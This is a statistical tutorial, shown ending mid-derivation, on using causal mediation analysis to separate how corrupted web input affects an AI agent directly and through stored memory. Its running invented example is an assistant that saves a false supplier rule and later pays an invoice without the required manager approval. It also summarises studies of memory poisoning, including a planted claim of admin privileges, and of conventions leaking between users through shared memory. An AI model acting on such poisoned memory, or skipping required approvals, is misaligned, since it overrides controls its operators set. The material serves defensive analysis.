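# Causal mediation analysis of corrupted inputs and agent memory

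## Agents, stored memory and the question of cause

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. An epidemiologist might use it to ask how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks occurs through changes in blood pressure rather than other routes. Blood pressure is the mediator in this example, a variable on a causal path between the cause and the outcome.

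The same question arises for AI agents, programs in which a language model reads material, decides what to do and acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system. An agent may read corrupted input, meaning false, biased or malicious material, whether or not anyone planted it. If the agent later misbehaves, the material may be in front of it at that moment, or the agent may have saved the material to long-term memory earlier and just read it back. In the second case, the memory is the mediator.

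### How an agent remembers

A language model works from the text in its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. A session is one continuous run with a single window. It starts with standing instructions and a request, and every message, opened document and tool result adds to the text. When a long session nears the limit, the software may condense the older text into a summary and continue. The next session starts with a fresh window, and information from the old one carries over only if something outside the model has saved it.

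An agent's persistent memory, here called its memory state, is everything stored outside the model that survives the end of a session and that the agent can read later. The simplest form is a list of saved facts. ChatGPT has had one since April 2024, and according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model added to it mainly on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. Since 2025, ChatGPT has also had something closer to a running summary, which a background process composes from many past chats. The 2026 version revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one.

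Other agents keep records of whole tasks and retrieve the ones that resemble the current one. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents. One of them, EHRAgent, writes database code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. For each new question, it retrieved the four most similar past questions, with their solutions, as examples to follow. An agent can also draw lessons from many tasks. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that handles hundreds of returns and then stores a general rule about who qualifies for an express replacement.

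Surveys sort these forms differently. Du uses categories from psychology: episodic memory for records of events, semantic memory for general facts, procedural memory for reusable skills, and working memory for the context window itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, sort by function into factual, experiential and working memory. For questions of cause, these categories matter less than how much the stored text differs from what the agent originally read. A retrieved record may be nearly verbatim, while a summary or a lesson is new text written by the memory writer, the model or program that turns what happened in a session into stored memory.

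Du puts the cycle of writing, storing, retrieving and using into two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first, the agent's policy π (usually a prompted language model) picks an action a based on the current input x, whatever the retrieval step R finds in the memory M, and its goals g. In the second, an update step U produces the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward r. Besides appending new entries, U may summarise, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete. Because actions and memory affect each other, a single bad write can corrupt the store for many steps.

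In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, the agent keeps text files in a directory. When a developer switches the tool on, the model receives an instruction to check that directory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works, because its context might be reset at any moment. The model only requests these file operations, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. The developer can therefore inspect, copy or alter the whole memory between sessions, which an epidemiologist cannot do with a patient's blood pressure.

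### The supplier page

This discussion uses one invented example throughout, an office assistant agent with a browser and access to its company's payment system. On Monday, an employee asks the assistant to look up a supplier's delivery times. The supplier's page also includes a false claim that its invoices need no approval. Company policy requires a manager to approve every invoice. The assistant reports the delivery times and saves a note: "Supplier invoices: no approval needed." On Thursday, in a new session, a colleague asks it to handle an invoice from the same supplier. The assistant reads its notes, reopens the page to check the bank details, and pays the invoice without approval.

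The page and the note were both in the context window when the assistant paid, so the log of Thursday's session cannot be used to determine which was responsible. Perhaps only the page would have been enough by itself, or only the note, or either one. Or perhaps the assistant skips approval only when it sees the rule in both places.

The repair depends on whether the note or the page caused the payment. If the note caused it, the assistant will go on paying unapproved invoices even if the company blocks the page or persuades the supplier to correct it. If the page caused it, deleting the note achieves little, because the next visit to the page will lead to the same payment and quite possibly to a new note. Similarly, OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory made from it, and tells them to remove the information from every place where it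 appears, including the memory summary, files and connected apps. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) warns that a company can also miss the memory and retrain the model, which leaves the false note where it was.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a similar case. An agent reads a malicious document and stores the claim that "User Alice has temporary admin privileges for all databases". When Alice later asks for database access, the agent retrieves the claim and grants her request.

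### Graphs, potential outcomes and confounding

Let X = 1 if the supplier page carries the false rule and X = 0 if it is clean. Let M be the memory state at the start of Thursday's session, and let Y = 1 if the assistant pays without approval. The causal graph has three arrows. The arrow from X to Y is the direct route, and the arrows from X to M and from M to Y form the memory route.

An arrow in such a graph means that one variable may directly affect another. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it means there is no direct effect (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, in *Causal Inference*). These graphs also usually forbid loops, so when an agent's memory and actions affect each other, each moment needs its own variables. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of misleading correlations in agent memory, uses separate nodes for the query, memory state, reasoning and response at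 every step, and sets the direction of the arrows by their order in time.

**Potential outcomes.** Write Y(1) for what the assistant would do on Thursday if the page carried the false rule, and Y(0) for what it would do if the page were clean. The effect of the page on average is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

and this is the total effect, by all routes together. In any single run only one of the two outcomes happens. The other has to come from somewhere else, and most of causal inference is about where. The link to actual data is an assumption called consistency: when X = 1, the observed Y equals Y(1). It presumes that "the corrupted page" is one definite thing. A page with the false rule in a footer and a page with the rule in a red banner are two different treatments and may have two different effects.

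Observed data alone can badly mislead, as a small example in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and Robins, shows. Twenty members of Zeus's family are candidates for a heart transplant. Ten would die if all twenty had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so its average effect is zero, although it would kill six of them and save six others. Thirteen actually have the transplant and seven of them die (54%), compared with three of the seven who go without (43%). Anyone who saw only those figures would think the operation dangerous.

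**Intervention.** The notation for this separates two quantities that are easy to run together:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

The first is the share of unapproved payments among runs in which the page happened to contain the rule. The second is what that share would be if someone put the rule on the page. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) uses the same contrast, between the outcomes we would encounter if X happened to equal x and those if we set X to x. Analysts can also intervene on memory, carrying out do(M = m) by opening the notes file and putting m in it.

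Wang and colleagues describe an intervention as replacing the mechanism that normally produces a variable with a fixed value, while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. They add that this does not always hold in real systems, since giving a treatment can change how the rest of the system responds. With agents, for example, the assistant might respond differently to a note that a researcher typed by hand, in a style the assistant never uses, than to one it wrote itself.

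**Confounding.** The two quantities come apart when some third variable C influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For the note and the payment:

if M ← C → Y, then in general P(Y | M = m) ≠ P(Y | do(M = m)).

Hernán and Robins imagine that aspirin halves the risk of death but that doctors prescribe it mainly to patients at high cardiovascular risk. Patients on aspirin then die more often than the rest, and a doctor who mistook this difference for the drug's effect would withhold a useful drug. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives a similar example for agents in a simulated household. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves old records that mention the microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. Because both follow from the task, the records would correlate with the action even if the agent ignored them. An analyst can account for a shared cause that appears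 in the logs, here by comparing runs that had the same task, but can't do this when the shared cause is a user's unstated preference, because the logs don't record it.

Both kinds occur in the supplier example. An employee who is always in a hurry may tell the assistant to save shortcuts and may also phrase requests as "just pay it". Notes about skipping approval would then accompany unapproved payments even if the notes did not cause them. The page is also a common cause of the note and the payment, so an analyst who compares runs with and without the note will attribute some of the page's effect to the note unless they hold the page constant. Using a coin flip to decide which version of the page the assistant gets would remove confounding between the page and the payment, because nothing else would influence the choice of page. However, the employee's hurry would still influence both the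 notes and the payments.

### What "direct context" means

The model reads its stored memory through the context window, so the direct route and the memory route can't be distinguished by whether information is in the context or in storage. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes from earlier sessions into the context before the user types anything.

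Direct context and memory have to be distinguished by how the text reached the current session's window. Direct context comes straight from the source without passing through the memory state, such as a page the agent opened, a file the user attached, or the result of a search. A stored note is memory even when it appears two lines away from the page it came from. Hu and colleagues' formula for an agent's choice of action makes the same distinction, with the current observation and the signal retrieved from memory as separate inputs.

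A page's direct influence and its influence through memory can overlap. Suppose Monday's note includes the page's address, and the assistant reopens the page on Thursday because of it. The text then comes from the source, but it would not have arrived without the note, so some of its influence passes through memory. To separate the two cleanly, an analyst has to decide beforehand whether the page is opened on Thursday and enforce that choice in every run.

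Mediation analysis is useful only when an input can affect the outcome both directly and through memory. Suppose Thursday's session starts with an empty context and the assistant cannot reopen the page, because the supplier has taken it down or the assistant has no browser in that session. The graph then has no arrow from X to Y. Any remaining effect of Monday's page must pass through the memory state, provided that Monday's session left nothing else behind, such as a changed setting in the payment software. The total effect therefore equals the effect through memory, and a simple comparison of clean and corrupted runs is enough to measure it. If the agent instead stores nothing, the whole effect is direct.

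### Corruption without an attacker

The causal question is the same whether the supplier planted the false rule or just has an outdated page. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several users from one shared memory, and shows how badly they can go wrong when nobody intends harm. One user states a convention that is right for their own work, and the agent stores it and later applies it to somebody else's request. In one case, a user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and adds that, for a clinical dashboard, microbiology cultures should count as lab tests. A later user asks for the most frequent lab tests without mentioning cultures, and gets a list that includes them.

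The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject. They kept only tasks that the agent, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, completed correctly without the convention. They ran each pair three times, with and without the earlier user's interaction in the shared state. The convention changed the output in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. Redefined terms did the most damage on one of the databases, changing the output in 89% of runs. Rules about rounding or formatting changed the output in 69% of runs on the other database but only 20% in Slack, where hardly anything depends on a computed number. On the database where redefined terms did the most damage, almost every failure was a confident wrong answer, which a user would have no reason to question.

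These rates are high partly because the researchers designed each convention to cause a checkable error in a related task. They are good evidence of how readily a stored convention spills over, but a poor guide to how often this would happen in an ordinary office. The comparison is a clean intervention on memory because the later user's request is identical in both arms and only the shared state differs. The whole effect therefore passes through memory. This holds even in the Slack setting, where the agent has the full history of all users in its context window, because that history reached the later session through the stored state.

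Yang and colleagues also tried having a model rewrite each interaction before storage to remove local conventions. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the two hospital databases, because the model removed the conventions from the wording but left them in the stored database code. A false rule can remain in a summary in much the same way.

An agent's own mistakes can also corrupt its memory. Xiong and colleagues compared ways of deciding which finished tasks to store. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, EHRAgent answered 16.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it stored every task it completed, and rose to 38.9% when it stored only answers that matched the known correct ones. The agents tended to repeat the output of a retrieved record when the new request closely resembled the old one. A wrong answer in memory therefore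 led to more wrong answers, which the agent that stored everything also added to its memory.

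## Direct, indirect and interaction effects

An analyst can measure how much of the supplier page's effect runs through the note by controlling for the note and seeing how much the effect shrinks. Social scientists have used this method for decades. The overview *Causal mediation analysis* traces the popularity of such studies to Baron and Kenny's *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (1986).

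### The regression method

Baron and Kenny's method fits three regression equations. For the supplier example, leaving out random error, they are:

M = i₁ + aX

Y = i₂ + tX

Y = i₃ + dX + bM

Here X is the page, M is the note, Y is unapproved payment and the i terms are constants. The coefficient a measures how much the false rule on the page raises the chance of a false note, and t is the total effect of the page on payment. The third equation includes both the page and the note, so b is the note's effect with the page held fixed, and d is the page's remaining effect with the note held fixed.

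The note counts as a mediator if a, t and b all differ from zero in the expected direction and d is smaller than t. Baron and Kenny speak of perfect mediation when d is zero. The product ab measures the indirect effect, and in linear equations the two routes add up exactly: t = d + ab. To test whether ab could be zero, an analyst divides it by its standard error, which Baron and Kenny give as

√(b²·SE(a)² + a²·SE(b)² + SE(a)²·SE(b)²).

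The method assumes that the outcome does not cause the mediator and that the analyst measures the mediator without error. Measurement errors usually make the indirect effect look smaller and the direct effect look larger. For example, an analyst who searches the assistant's notes only for the words "no approval" would miss a paraphrase and attribute some of the note's effect to the page's direct effect.

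Because b is a single number, the third equation also contains the less visible assumption that the note has the same effect whether the page is clean or corrupted. The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* lists this as a limitation of methods that multiply coefficients. Baron and Kenny did discuss moderators, which are variables that change the strength of another variable's effect. They tested for moderators with a product term such as XM and sketched a model in which one variable is both moderator and mediator, but their basic test for mediation has no product term.

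### What goes wrong with an interaction

Suppose the memory writer records the false rule in 80% of sessions with the corrupted page and never in sessions with the clean one. Let M = 1 when Thursday's notes contain the false rule. The assistant then pays without approval with these invented probabilities:

| | No false note | False note |
|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Corrupted page | 0.30 | 0.90 |

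The corrupted page raises the probability by 0.28 when there is no false note and by 0.48 when there is one. By itself, the page adds 0.28 and the note adds 0.40, which makes 0.68, but together they add 0.88. The extra 0.20 is the interaction:

0.90 − 0.30 − 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.20.

An analyst who fits the three equations to ordinary logs will not notice the interaction. A clean page never leaves a false note, so the logs contain only three of the four combinations of page and note. The third equation fits those three perfectly, with d = 0.28 and b = 0.60. The indirect effect is then 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, and adding the direct effect of 0.28 gives the correct total of 0.76. But this fit includes the whole interaction in the indirect effect, through memory. It predicts a payment rate of 0.62 for a clean page with a false note, when the true rate is 0.42, and the logs contain no such runs to reveal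 the error.

If the analyst instead sets up all four combinations in equal numbers, the same equation gives d = 0.38 and b = 0.50. With the same 80% recording rate, the indirect effect is 0.40, so the direct and indirect effects now add up to 0.78, more than the total effect. The estimates changed only because the mix of runs changed; the assistant behaves exactly as before.

Adding the product term XM fixes the fit, giving coefficients of 0.28 for the page, 0.40 for the note and 0.20 for the product. The equation does not determine whether the 0.20 belongs to the direct or the indirect route.

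Payment is also a yes-or-no outcome. According to the review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, the traditional method gives the same estimates as causal mediation analysis when there is one mediator and both it and the outcome are continuous, but the two can differ when the outcome is binary. Estimates from logistic regression then have a causal meaning only if the outcome is rare. An assistant that pays without approval in most corrupted sessions does not meet that condition.

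### Effects as comparisons between potential outcomes

The alternative is to define each effect without reference to any regression. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) did this for epidemiology, and Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) extended the idea to causal graphs.

M(x) denotes the notes that would exist after version x of the page, and Y(x, m) denotes what the assistant would do on Thursday with page x and notes m. Nesting them gives Y(1, M(0)), which is what the assistant would do if the page carried the false rule but the notes were the ones a clean page would have produced. No ordinary run produces this combination, and estimating the outcome requires assumptions that the next section covers.

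For the supplier example, assume that whether the memory writer saves the rule has nothing to do with how readily the assistant would pay. The four averages then follow from the table of probabilities:

E[Y(0, M(0))] = 0.02

E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.30

E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.34

E[Y(1, M(1))] = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78

The effects are differences between these averages, except for the controlled direct effect, which fixes the notes at one chosen content m in every run.

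| Effect | Formula | Supplier page |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 0.78 − 0.02 = 0.76 |
| Controlled direct effect | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | 0.28 without the false note, 0.48 with it |
| Pure direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 |
| Total direct effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] | 0.78 − 0.34 = 0.44 |
| Pure indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32 |
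| Total indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] | 0.78 − 0.30 = 0.48 |

The pure effects measure the result of changing one route while the other stays clean. The total direct and total indirect effects measure the result of changing one route while the other is already corrupted, so they include the interaction. The pure direct and total indirect effects add up to 0.76, and so do the total direct and pure indirect effects. The two pure effects add up to 0.60. The difference of 0.16 is the interaction (0.20) multiplied by the share of corrupted sessions in which the note exists (80%).

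All four of these direct and indirect effects are also called "natural", which causes confusion. Robins and Richardson (2010) explain in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect and renamed it the natural direct effect. The new name emphasises that the mediator varies from case to case as it naturally would, instead of being fixed at one level for all cases. The natural indirect effect, however, has two definitions. Pearl's formula keeps the input clean and changes only the mediator, which gives 0.32 for the supplier page. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the term for Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect, which gives 0.48. Anyone reading a reported natural indirect effect for memory therefore needs to check which version of the page the formula holds fixed.

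Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive, because the analyst sets the mediator's level, and the natural effects descriptive. In one of his examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without treatment there would be no aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor prescribes aspirin with or without the drug. The same applies to an assistant that skips approval only when it sees the false rule in both the page and the note, where the page corresponds to the drug and the note to the aspirin.

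There is no controlled indirect effect, because analysts can block the memory route by fixing the notes, but the direct route has no intermediate variable to fix. Many analysts have therefore subtracted a controlled direct effect from the total effect and called the remainder indirect. For the supplier page, the remainder is 0.48 if they fix the notes without the false rule and 0.28 if they fix them with it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that when there is an interaction, the remainder no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation as an indirect effect.

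### The four-way decomposition

In 2014, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed reporting the interaction separately. His four-way decomposition splits the total effect into a part due to neither mediation nor interaction, a part due to interaction only, a part due to both, and a part due to mediation only. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas for any reference content m* of the mediator. Averaged over runs, and with both possible reference contents for the supplier page, they are:

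| Component | Formula | m* = no false note | m* = false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | E[Y(1, m\*) − Y(0, m\*)] | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Reference interaction | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, m\*) + Y(0, m\*)] | 0 | −0.20 |
| Mediated interaction | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))] | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Pure indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 0.32 | 0.32 |

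The values in each column add up to 0.76. The reference interaction is the pure direct effect minus the controlled direct effect. It is zero in the first column because a clean page never leaves a false note, so the notes match the reference. In the second column, the controlled direct effect is the effect for an assistant whose notes always contain the false rule, and the −0.20 corrects for the absence of such notes in clean sessions. The mediated interaction does not depend on the reference.

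The reference interaction matters when the memory can be wrong for reasons other than the corrupted page. Suppose another employee's mistaken remark leaves the false rule in the notes in 10% of clean sessions, while corrupted sessions still have it in 80%. The total effect falls to 0.72, since the assistant now pays without approval in 6% of clean sessions. With the absence of the false note as the reference level, the components are 0.28 for the controlled direct effect, 0.02 for the reference interaction, 0.14 for the mediated interaction and 0.28 for the pure indirect effect. The 0.02 comes from sessions that would have contained the false note even without the corrupted page, and in which the note increased the page's direct effect.

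### Who gets the interaction

In the original example, the total effect of 0.76 is the sum of 0.28 from the page alone, 0.32 from the note alone and 0.16 from their interaction. Memory's share is 0.32 / 0.76, or 42%, when measured by the pure indirect effect, and 0.48 / 0.76, or 63%, when measured by the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction. Both are correct, and more data would not give a reason to prefer one over the other.

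The gap can be much larger. An assistant might always save the false rule after a corrupted page but skip approval only when it sees the rule in both the page and memory. Both pure effects are then zero and the whole effect is interaction, so memory's share is 0% by the pure indirect effect and 100% by the total indirect effect. If the assistant instead skips approval when it sees the rule in either place, both pure effects are 1, the interaction is −1, and the two shares are reversed.

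An average interaction can also combine these two kinds of behaviour. If neither the page nor the note ever makes the assistant more careful, the 0.20 in the supplier example is the share of cases in which payment requires both, minus the share in which either alone is enough. Shares of 20% and 0% fit the numbers, as do 30% and 10%.

Statisticians have not settled on one way to divide the effect. Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, says it is difficult to prefer any one decomposition in general, but recommends a particular three-way split when cases are sorted by how the mediator responds to the treatment. In the supplier example, this sorting separates the 20% of sessions in which the memory writer would save nothing false from the 80% in which it would save the rule if the page were corrupted. The page's effect is 0.28 in the first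 group, all of it direct. In the second group it is 0.88, with 0.28 from the page alone, 0.40 from the note alone and 0.20 from their interaction. The weighted average is again 0.76.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the mediated interaction can be informative, though researchers often treat it as a nuisance. For the supplier page, it would show that 0.16 of the effect disappears whichever of the two sources the company removes.

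Related interactions do occur in agents. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, removed suspect records and measured how the agent's answers changed. For one class of attacks, removing a group of records together made 88.9% of the poisoned answers clean, and the study attributes the corruption to interactions among the records beyond their individual effects. These interactions occur within the memory route, so they are not evidence that a page and a note would interact. But they make it risky to assume, as the regression method does, that the effects of corrupted texts in the same context are additive.

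### Which effect answers which question

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) argues that researchers should choose the effect according to what they want to learn. For the company with the supplier problem, the choice depends mostly on what it can change.

If the company deletes the note while the corrupted page stays online, the rate of unapproved payment falls from 0.78 to 0.30, a reduction of 0.48, which is the total indirect effect. If it blocks the page on Thursday but leaves the note, the rate falls from 0.78 to 0.34, a reduction of 0.44, which is the total direct effect. Doing both reduces the rate by 0.76, to 0.02. The separate reductions add up to 0.92 because each repair removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice. Once the company has blocked the page, deleting the note removes only a further 0.32, the pure indirect effect. A security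 team that measures each repair separately and adds up the benefits would therefore overstate their combined benefit.

Deleting false notes can also prevent more unapproved payments than stopping the page from producing them. In the variation where 10% of clean sessions have a false note anyway, wiping the false rule from every memory lowers the rate of unapproved payments under a corrupted page from 0.78 to 0.30. A filter that only prevents the assistant from copying rules off supplier pages lowers it to 0.36, because false notes from the other employee's mistake remain. The filter's reduction of 0.42 is the total indirect effect. Wiping reduces the rate by 0.48, of which 0.44 is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect (0.72 − 0.28). The remaining 0.04 is the rise in unapproved payments that the other employee's mistake causes even when the page is clean. Pearl makes a similar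 distinction with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. If the manufacturer removes this side effect, patients will still get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them.

Controlled direct effects are useful to a company that plans to set the contents of memory itself. For example, it might give every assistant a standard note saying that all invoices need a manager's approval. The company would then need to know the effect of the corrupted page with that note in memory. This effect could be well below 0.28, and the company would have to measure it because it can't be calculated from the four probabilities. The 0.48 applies to assistants that already have the false rule in memory and that nobody can easily correct, for example because the notes belong to a customer.

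Robins and Greenland showed that an experiment controlling both the exposure and the mediator can estimate the fraction of exposure-induced disease that controlling the mediator would prevent, even when the two interact and the direct and indirect effects can't be separated. In the original supplier example, keeping the notes free of the false rule prevents 0.48 of the 0.76, or 63%. This equals memory's larger share only because clean sessions never have the false note. In the variation, keeping the notes free of the rule prevents 0.44 of 0.72, or 61%, while the total indirect effect is 58% of the total.

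None of these figures accounts for how often the assistant meets a corrupted page. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) describes population intervention effects, which compare the current population with one in which nobody has the harmful exposure. Unexposed cases contribute nothing to these effects. If one in ten of the supplier pages the assistant visits carries the false rule, removing the rule from all of them would lower the overall rate of unapproved payment by 0.1 × 0.76, or about 8 percentage points.

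If the company only wants to explain why payments went wrong across many sessions, it has no planned repair to determine whether to attribute the interaction to the page or the note. It should therefore report three parts: 0.28 from the page alone, 0.32 from the note alone and 0.16 from their interaction.

### Why a percentage misleads

A statement such as "63% of the effect was due to memory" doesn't show whether the interaction was counted in memory's share. The percentage also depends on factors that have little to do with how the assistant uses its memory, such as how often the memory writer saves the false rule. If the writer saved it in 40% of corrupted sessions instead of 80%, and all four payment probabilities stayed the same, the assistant would respond to its notes exactly as before, but memory's share would fall from 42% to 31% by the pure indirect effect and from 63% to 46% by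 the total indirect effect.

The percentage mediated cannot be read as a share when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl takes an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis. The total effect could be close to zero even though both routes matter a great deal. An agent's memory can be similarly protective. Suppose the memory writer always responds to the corrupted page with the warning "This supplier claims that its invoices need no approval; check with a manager", and that this keeps the rate of unapproved payment at 0.03. With no note, the rate is 0.30 for the corrupted page and 0.02 for the clean one, as before. The pure direct effect is 0.28, the total indirect effect is −0.27 and the total effect is 0.01, so memory's share is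 −2,700%. Lecture slides from Queen's University (2024) warn that the proportion mediated can be negative or exceed 100%, and advise against using it on its own as evidence for or against mediation. The total effect of 0.01 could also make the page look harmless, although switching off the assistant's memory would raise the rate for the corrupted page to 0.30.

Even the direction of an interaction depends on the scale. In the original example, the page and the note together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, so they reinforce each other on the difference scale. On the ratio scale, they weaken each other. The page alone multiplies the risk by 15 and the note alone by 21, so both would multiply it by 315 if the effects multiplied, but together they multiply it by only 45. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* notes that the direct and indirect effects multiply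 to give the total effect on the ratio scale. In this example, the pure direct ratio of 15 times the total indirect ratio of 2.6 gives 39, which equals the total ratio of 0.78 divided by 0.02.

A report on an agent can avoid most of these problems by giving the four averages (0.02, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.78) instead of a percentage. Readers can then calculate the pure and total effects on either scale and see how large the interaction is. To calculate a controlled direct effect, they also need the payment rates with the notes fixed at the content that interests them.

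## The assumptions behind a split into routes

Ordinary logs supply only two of the four averages for the supplier page, 0.02 and 0.78. The other two, 0.30 and 0.34, are for sessions that combine one version of the page with the notes from the other. To estimate them from ordinary logs, the analyst has to assume that logged sessions can stand in for these missing ones.

### Consistency, interference and positivity

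Consistency, the link between the potential outcomes and the log, has to cover the notes as well as the payment. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, states it in two parts. In the notation of the supplier example, they are:

If X = x, then M = M(x).

If X = x and M = m, then Y = Y(x, m).

In words, the notes in the log are the ones that this version of the page produces, and the payment in the log is the one that this page and these notes produce. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds a third part for the pairings that never occur:

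If M(x′) = m, then Y(x, M(x′)) = Y(x, m).

The split assumes that a note has the same effect whichever page produced it. Agents can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the analyst sets M = 1 whenever the notes contain the false rule. "Supplier invoices: no approval needed" and "The supplier says its invoices need no approval" both count, but the assistant may obey the first and query the second. If corrupted pages mostly lead to the blunt wording and other mistakes to the cautious one, the effect of M = 1 depends on how the false rule got into the notes.

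The potential outcomes also assume that runs do not interfere with each other:

Yᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ, m₁, …, mₙ) = Yᵢ(xᵢ, mᵢ).

The analysis assumes that what the assistant does in run i depends only on the page and notes in that run. Statisticians usually include this in the stable unit treatment value assumption, the first condition listed in *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026). Agents that share a memory violate it. A session with a corrupted page may write a note that a session with a clean page then reads, much as conventions spread between users in Yang and colleagues' study. Two runs can also interfere through the payment system, because once one run pays an invoice, it is no longer there for the other. In a test, giving each run its own copy of the memory and the payment system solves both problems. In logs from a live system, the analyst may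 have to treat everyone who shares a memory as one unit.

Positivity requires that the combinations the analyst needs do occur. Let C stand for everything the analyst recorded from before the assistant met the page, such as the employee, the task and the model version. Then

0 < P(X = 1 | C) < 1, and P(M = m | X = x, C) > 0

for both versions of the page and every content m. The supplier example fails this condition. A clean page never leaves a false note, so the logs cannot supply the payment rate of 0.42 for that combination, and the average of 0.34 depends on it. The average of 0.30 is safe, since it needs only corrupted sessions without a false note, and 20% of corrupted sessions are like that. The conditions listed in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* reflect this difference. For a corrupted page with clean-page notes, they require only that the notes clean pages produce also turn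 up sometimes after corrupted pages. Ordinary logs can therefore supply the pure direct effect of 0.28 and the total indirect effect of 0.48, but not the total direct effect or the pure indirect effect.

Positivity and consistency are also hard to satisfy together. Treating every distinct wording as a different memory makes M well defined, but hardly any wording occurs after both versions of the page. Grouping the wordings restores positivity but makes M ambiguous again, especially when the memory is a free summary.

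### Sequential ignorability

The remaining assumptions rule out shared causes. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, combine them into sequential ignorability, which has two lines (the symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of"):

{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C = c

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C = c

Both conditions must hold for every m and c and for x and x′ equal to 0 or 1. The top line means that, among sessions with the same C, the version of the page is unrelated to how the assistant would write notes or pay. The bottom line means that, among sessions with the same C and the same page, the presence of the false note is unrelated to how readily the assistant would pay.

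Pearl used different conditions in 2001. For the average E[Y(x, M(x′))], the analyst must be able to estimate how Y(x, m) and M(x′) are distributed given C, and must also assume

Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x′) | C.

Pearl checks this by deleting every arrow in the causal graph that leaves the page or the notes. Any remaining connection between the notes and the payment comes from a shared cause, which C has to block. Imai and colleagues show that sequential ignorability implies Pearl's conditions and that the difference is only technical in practice. The two sets of conditions are equivalent when the page is random given C and the analyst wants both the pure and the total indirect effect. Imai and colleagues consider their version easier to judge, because people can picture a randomly assigned mediator more readily than independence between two potential outcomes.

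For practical use, it helps to separate the requirement into four conditions, as *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* does.

| No shared cause of | Formula | A violation in the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Page and payment | Y(x, m) ⊥ X given C | Corrupted pages turn up mostly in departments that skip approval anyway |
| Page and notes | M(x) ⊥ X given C | The false rule appears in the same week that the company installs a new memory writer |
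| Notes and payment | Y(x, m) ⊥ M given X = x and C | A hurried employee asks for shortcuts in the notes and for quick payment |
| Notes under one page, payment under the other | Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x′) given C | The page changes a software setting that affects both the notes and the payment |

### The mediation formula

These conditions turn an average that no log contains into one that the analyst can calculate. The derivation starts by sorting sessions according to the notes that page x′ would produce. Leaving C out for readability, it runs:

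E[Y(x, M(x′))]

= Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | M(x′) = m] · P(M(x′) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(x, m)] · P(M(x′) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | X = x, M = m] · P(M(x′) = m | X = x′)

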